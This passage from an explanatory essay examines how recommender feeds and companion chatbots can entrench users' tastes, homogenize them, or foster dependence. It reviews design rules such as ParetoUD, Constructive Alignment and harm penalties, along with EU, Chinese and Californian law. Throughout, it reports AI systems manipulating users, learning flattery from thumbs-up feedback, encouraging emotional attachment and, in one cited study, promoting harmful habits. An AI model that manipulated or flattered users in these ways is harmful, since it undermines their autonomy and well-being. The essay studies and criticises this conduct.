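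Leaving Bob alone seems right, but the constrained rule and ParetoUD would also stop Diana's AI trainer from nudging her off the couch.

ParetoUD permits only inaction in Bob's case, even though conspiracist Bob values it at −1,000. Natural Bob values ten steps of inaction at 100. Replacing just one of them with a conspiracy theory changes a 10 into a −100 and brings his total down to −10, so any policy that shows him a theory fails. Kanwal and Tran object that a rule like this would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues think that perhaps nobody should build a system with no unambiguously good action available.

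ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Suppose the system could play Bob music, worth 40 a step to natural Bob and −50 to conspiracist Bob. Both would prefer ten steps of music to ten steps of nothing. But ParetoUD would also allow eight steps of music and two conspiracy theories. Natural Bob would value that at 120, which is still more than 100, and conspiracist Bob would like it better than music alone. Because the rule compares totals, a system that is useful enough could include some influence that Bob objects to.

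No rule on the list is right for every case, but Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having settled which of a person's changing preferences should count.

### A penalty that changes nothing

A designer could keep the usual objective and subtract a penalty for harm. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* that this may have no effect.

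In their model, a platform never recommends harmful content, but a user who ignores its recommendations may find some elsewhere. Let $p$ be the probability that she clicks on a recommendation and $h$ the probability that something she finds for herself is harmful. With a penalty of size $\lambda$, the platform's score is

$$p - \lambda(1-p)h = (1+\lambda h)p - \lambda h.$$

If her tastes are fixed, $h$ is fixed too, and the score always rises with $p$. The highest-scoring policy is then the one that gets the most clicks, however large the penalty.

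This changes if recommendations affect her tastes. Suppose $\lambda = 5$ and $h = 0.1$. A feed of violent films gets a click 60% of the time and scores 0.40, while a milder feed gets one 50% of the time and scores 0.25. But if the violent films triple her interest in harmful content, so that $h$ becomes 0.3, their score falls to zero and the milder feed wins. (These numbers are invented.)

Chee and colleagues tested policies that allow for changing tastes, using simulated users based on MovieLens data. They used parental guidance from the film site IMDb to decide which films were harmful. Their policies did up to 77% better than the alternatives at getting clicks while reducing harm, but the researchers had assumed how users' tastes would change.

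An entrenchment penalty could fail in the same way if engineers trained the feed as though tastes never changed. The safe-shift penalty avoids this by forecasting how people's tastes will change, but it then depends on the accuracy of that forecast.

### Asking people how they want to change

A company could ask each person how she wants her tastes to develop, instead of choosing one rule for everybody. Ashton and Franklin think asking is the only way to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They criticize the safe-shift penalty and similar methods for ignoring people's meta-preferences, which are their wishes about how their own tastes develop.

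Under one proposal, a recommender that could predict how an item would change a user's preferences would ask for her consent before showing it, much as film classification warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. The recommender could also show her the preferences it had inferred, so that she could correct mistakes, such as a love of 1970s musicals inferred from a week when her mother was staying.

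Meta-preferences are a promising guide partly because they tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A new burger restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But nobody can reliably predict how one song will affect a listener's taste, and a feed that asked for consent before every song would be too annoying to use. It seems more realistic to occasionally ask listeners a general question, such as whether they would like to get into something new this year.

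The company also has a conflict of interest. It writes the question, interprets the answer and checks whether it has complied. Someone who says she wants to spend only half an hour a day on Instagram is asking Meta to give up some advertising revenue. Carroll and colleagues point out that commercial pressure will often conflict with users' well-being, and that the problem is hard even for a developer without that pressure.

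Even if a company honestly asks users what they want, its own feed might have produced their answers. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change someone's meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her apparent consent. Entrenchment is easier because it doesn't require changing her meta-preferences. A listener who has never suspected that she might like jazz will ask for more ambient music. Asking her before she starts using the feed would help a little, but her answer would go out of date.

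### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran try to combine several of these ideas in what they call Constructive Alignment. The system would aim to increase a person's well-being, as best it could estimate it, within five limits:

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much she would object to the whole experience when looking back on it.
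- Bounded influence limits how far her preferences can move from a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity means that factual errors behind her preferences shouldn't get worse.
- Empowerment under uncertainty means keeping her options open when the system isn't sure what she wants.

They call these limits meta-preferences, although designers would set them.

Bounded influence compares her average preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with her average preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

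$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B.$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $B$ is the total influence allowed. Suppose metal makes up 70% of a listener's plays, and that share would have fallen by 2 percentage points a month, but her feed keeps it there. The gap is 2 points after one month, 4 after two and 6 after three. If $B$ is 50, the feed breaks the limit in the seventh month, when the gaps add up to 56. This limit can therefore detect a feed that freezes her taste, which a penalty for change can't.

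Because it compares averages, it would still miss a feed that held her at 70% when she might otherwise have ended up at either 50% or 90%. A second limit is meant to restrict how fast her preferences change, but it caps the size of the gap at every step. It would also rule out a large change that happened slowly, such as coming to love opera over ten years.

Inner coherence and reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Alice, because she ends up with less inner conflict and is happy with what her assistant did. Empowerment comes closest to what the ambient listener may have lost, the chance to become interested in something else.

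Nobody has tested whether the approach works. Kanwal and Tran present it as a sketch and leave designers to choose the baseline, the size of each limit and how to measure people's preferences. They suggest that a chatbot tutor's baseline might be a human tutor. Unless these choices are settled, two companies could both claim to follow Constructive Alignment while building very different products.

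### Controls, resets and more variety

A simpler option is to give people controls and let them decide. But Stray and colleagues warn that having control is different from feeling in control. They cite research in which controls that did nothing could still make people more satisfied, and other research in which people might not notice controls with large effects. So we can't tell whether a new settings page works from a survey showing that users like it.

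Getting people to use controls is also difficult. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems. The best evidence that people use some controls comes from the screen-time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. But those limits applied only to time, and many of the people who set them presumably already wanted to cut down.

A reset, which clears a feed's record of what someone has played, is useful to a listener who no longer likes ambient music and is tired of skipping it. It does little for a listener who still likes ambient music, because she has no reason to use it, and if she did, her choices would soon lead the feed to recommend the same music again. Similarly, deleting a chatbot's memory of someone's emails doesn't teach her to write them herself.

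Controls can also help people harm themselves. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should refuse someone's request for dieting videos if it can infer that she has an eating disorder.

Designers could add variety by default, so that users don't have to change a setting. But the political video experiments suggest that people offered a balanced choice still favour their own side, and that watching more balanced news may not change their attitudes. Larger catalogues and causal corrections to the training data have helped in some simulations, but the simulations don't show whether real people's tastes would become less entrenched.

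Adding variety to feeds can also make listeners more alike if everyone gets the same additions. Adding the same famous jazz album to every feed would have this effect, while giving each listener a different unfamiliar album could avoid it.

Dependence needs different remedies. A chatbot could offer to comment on a user's draft email before offering to write one for them. It could also be less warm, to avoid the attachment that Kirk and colleagues found with relationship-seeking chatbots. But a company that rewards its chatbot for users' daily visits would train it to undo these changes.

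### Does the EU's ban on manipulation apply?

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the ban has been in place since 2 February 2025. A company can't sell or use an AI system in the EU if all of these are true:

- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
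- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
- They do this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", which leads people to "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken".
- The result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, someone "significant harm".

The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how authorities should apply the ban. They aren't binding, and they recommend a narrow interpretation because the fines are so high.

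Reinforcing a choice can meet the condition about decisions, because the choice is compared with what the person would otherwise have done, regardless of what they did before. For example, a false notification brought back the man who was about to give up short videos. He wouldn't otherwise have decided to open the app, even though he had done so every night for three years. If he would have kept watching anyway, the ban would be much harder to apply.

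The ambient listener's case is weaker. Her plays in December might count as decisions she wouldn't otherwise have taken, if someone could show that she would have drifted towards jazz. The European Commission also says that an informed decision requires knowing the options and how the system might affect one's behaviour, and she may know neither. But it classes personalized recommendations as persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and respects users' preferences and controls. A feed that hid jazz might still be close to misdirection, one of the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques, which draws attention to some things so that people miss others.

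Nobody at the company has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they get better human feedback. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation, as long as the company has taken suitable precautions. A company that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would therefore have a stronger claim to this exception if it had tested for flattery first.

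The harm condition rules out most cases of entrenched taste. In one of the European Commission's examples, a music platform detects listeners' emotions and plays songs to suit their moods, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission doesn't consider this likely to cause significant harm, because people are "just listening to music". A feed that only kept someone listening to ambient music would presumably be even less likely to cause such harm.

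Severe dependence can meet the harm condition. The European Commission gives the example of a companionship app that makes people emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicide. But a companion that is appealing and gets people to use it more is allowed if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A woman who can no longer write her own emails would have little chance of showing that she had suffered such harm.

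In another of the European Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot gives certain users dangerous exercise advice that they can reasonably be expected to follow. The ban would apply even though most users might be fine and the company meant no harm. The example closely resembles the study by Williams and colleagues, in which a simulated therapy chatbot encouraged harmful habits in a small group of users.

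A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A system can break it without impairing anyone's ability to make an informed decision, which makes the ban easier to apply to children. The European Commission mentions games that use unpredictable rewards to keep children playing and chatbots that encourage unhealthy attachment. An adult's loneliness alone isn't enough for this ban to apply, although exploiting it could still break Article 5(1)(a).

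Neither ban is much use against homogenization. Article 5(1)(a) does mention groups, but the main harms the European Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. It treats wider harm to society mostly as something that can make those harms worse. The bans wouldn't cover a jazz club closing because its customers happily found other music.

### Addictive feeds and companion chatbots

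Other laws don't require proof of manipulation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public debate, media pluralism and people's mental well-being. They also have to offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling the user. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, complying with this law can help a company show that it complies with the AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation.

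The duty to assess systemic risks suits homogenization better than the AI Act does, because a regulator doesn't need to find a particular person whose decision changed. The duty could apply if millions of people were getting the same slanted news, though it would be much harder to use against a shop that sold everyone the same lamp.

Offering a feed without profiling could help a user whose feed has narrowed around her past choices, but only if she switches to it. Without profiling, however, a platform might show everyone whatever is popular, which had a strong homogenizing effect in the simulation by Chaney and colleagues. A law meant to give people more control could therefore reduce entrenchment while making people more alike.

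The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act against addictive design. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can contest it. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026, which would deal with addictive design through consumer law. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on it before it became law.

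China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 addressed dependence more directly than the European laws do. Under the draft, companies could not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. They also had to watch for signs of dependence, remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave a conversation easily. Watching for dependence has a drawback, since companies have to monitor people's emotions in some of their most private conversations.

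California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies have to make clear that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, and have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. They also have to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that requirement.

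Reminders based on session length could easily miss the problem. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached through conversations of five to ten minutes, so a reminder set for two or three hours would never have appeared.

### Which outcomes does each measure reach?

| Measure | Entrenchment | Homogenization | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on departing from a baseline | Yes, if the baseline is right | Mostly no, since they assess people one at a time | Only if they also measure abilities and habits |
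| Asking people how they want to change | Only if they already suspect they want something else | No | Yes, for people who want to rely on it less |
| Controls and resets | Only for dissatisfied users | No | Time limits can help |
| More variety by default | Possibly | Yes, if different people get different things | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Only with manipulation and serious harm | Hardly ever | Severe cases |
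| Digital Services Act | Partly, through feeds without profiling | Partly, though such feeds could make it worse | Addictive design on the largest platforms |
| Chinese and Californian chatbot rules | No | No | Partly |

Lawmakers have done the most about dependence, which has identifiable victims, some of them children. They could address homogenization by requiring large platforms to report how much different users' feeds overlap, and how much they would overlap under a simpler recommender. These reports would reveal changes that no individual user could notice. But someone would still have to decide how much overlap is too much, and the answer might reasonably be different for lamps than for news.
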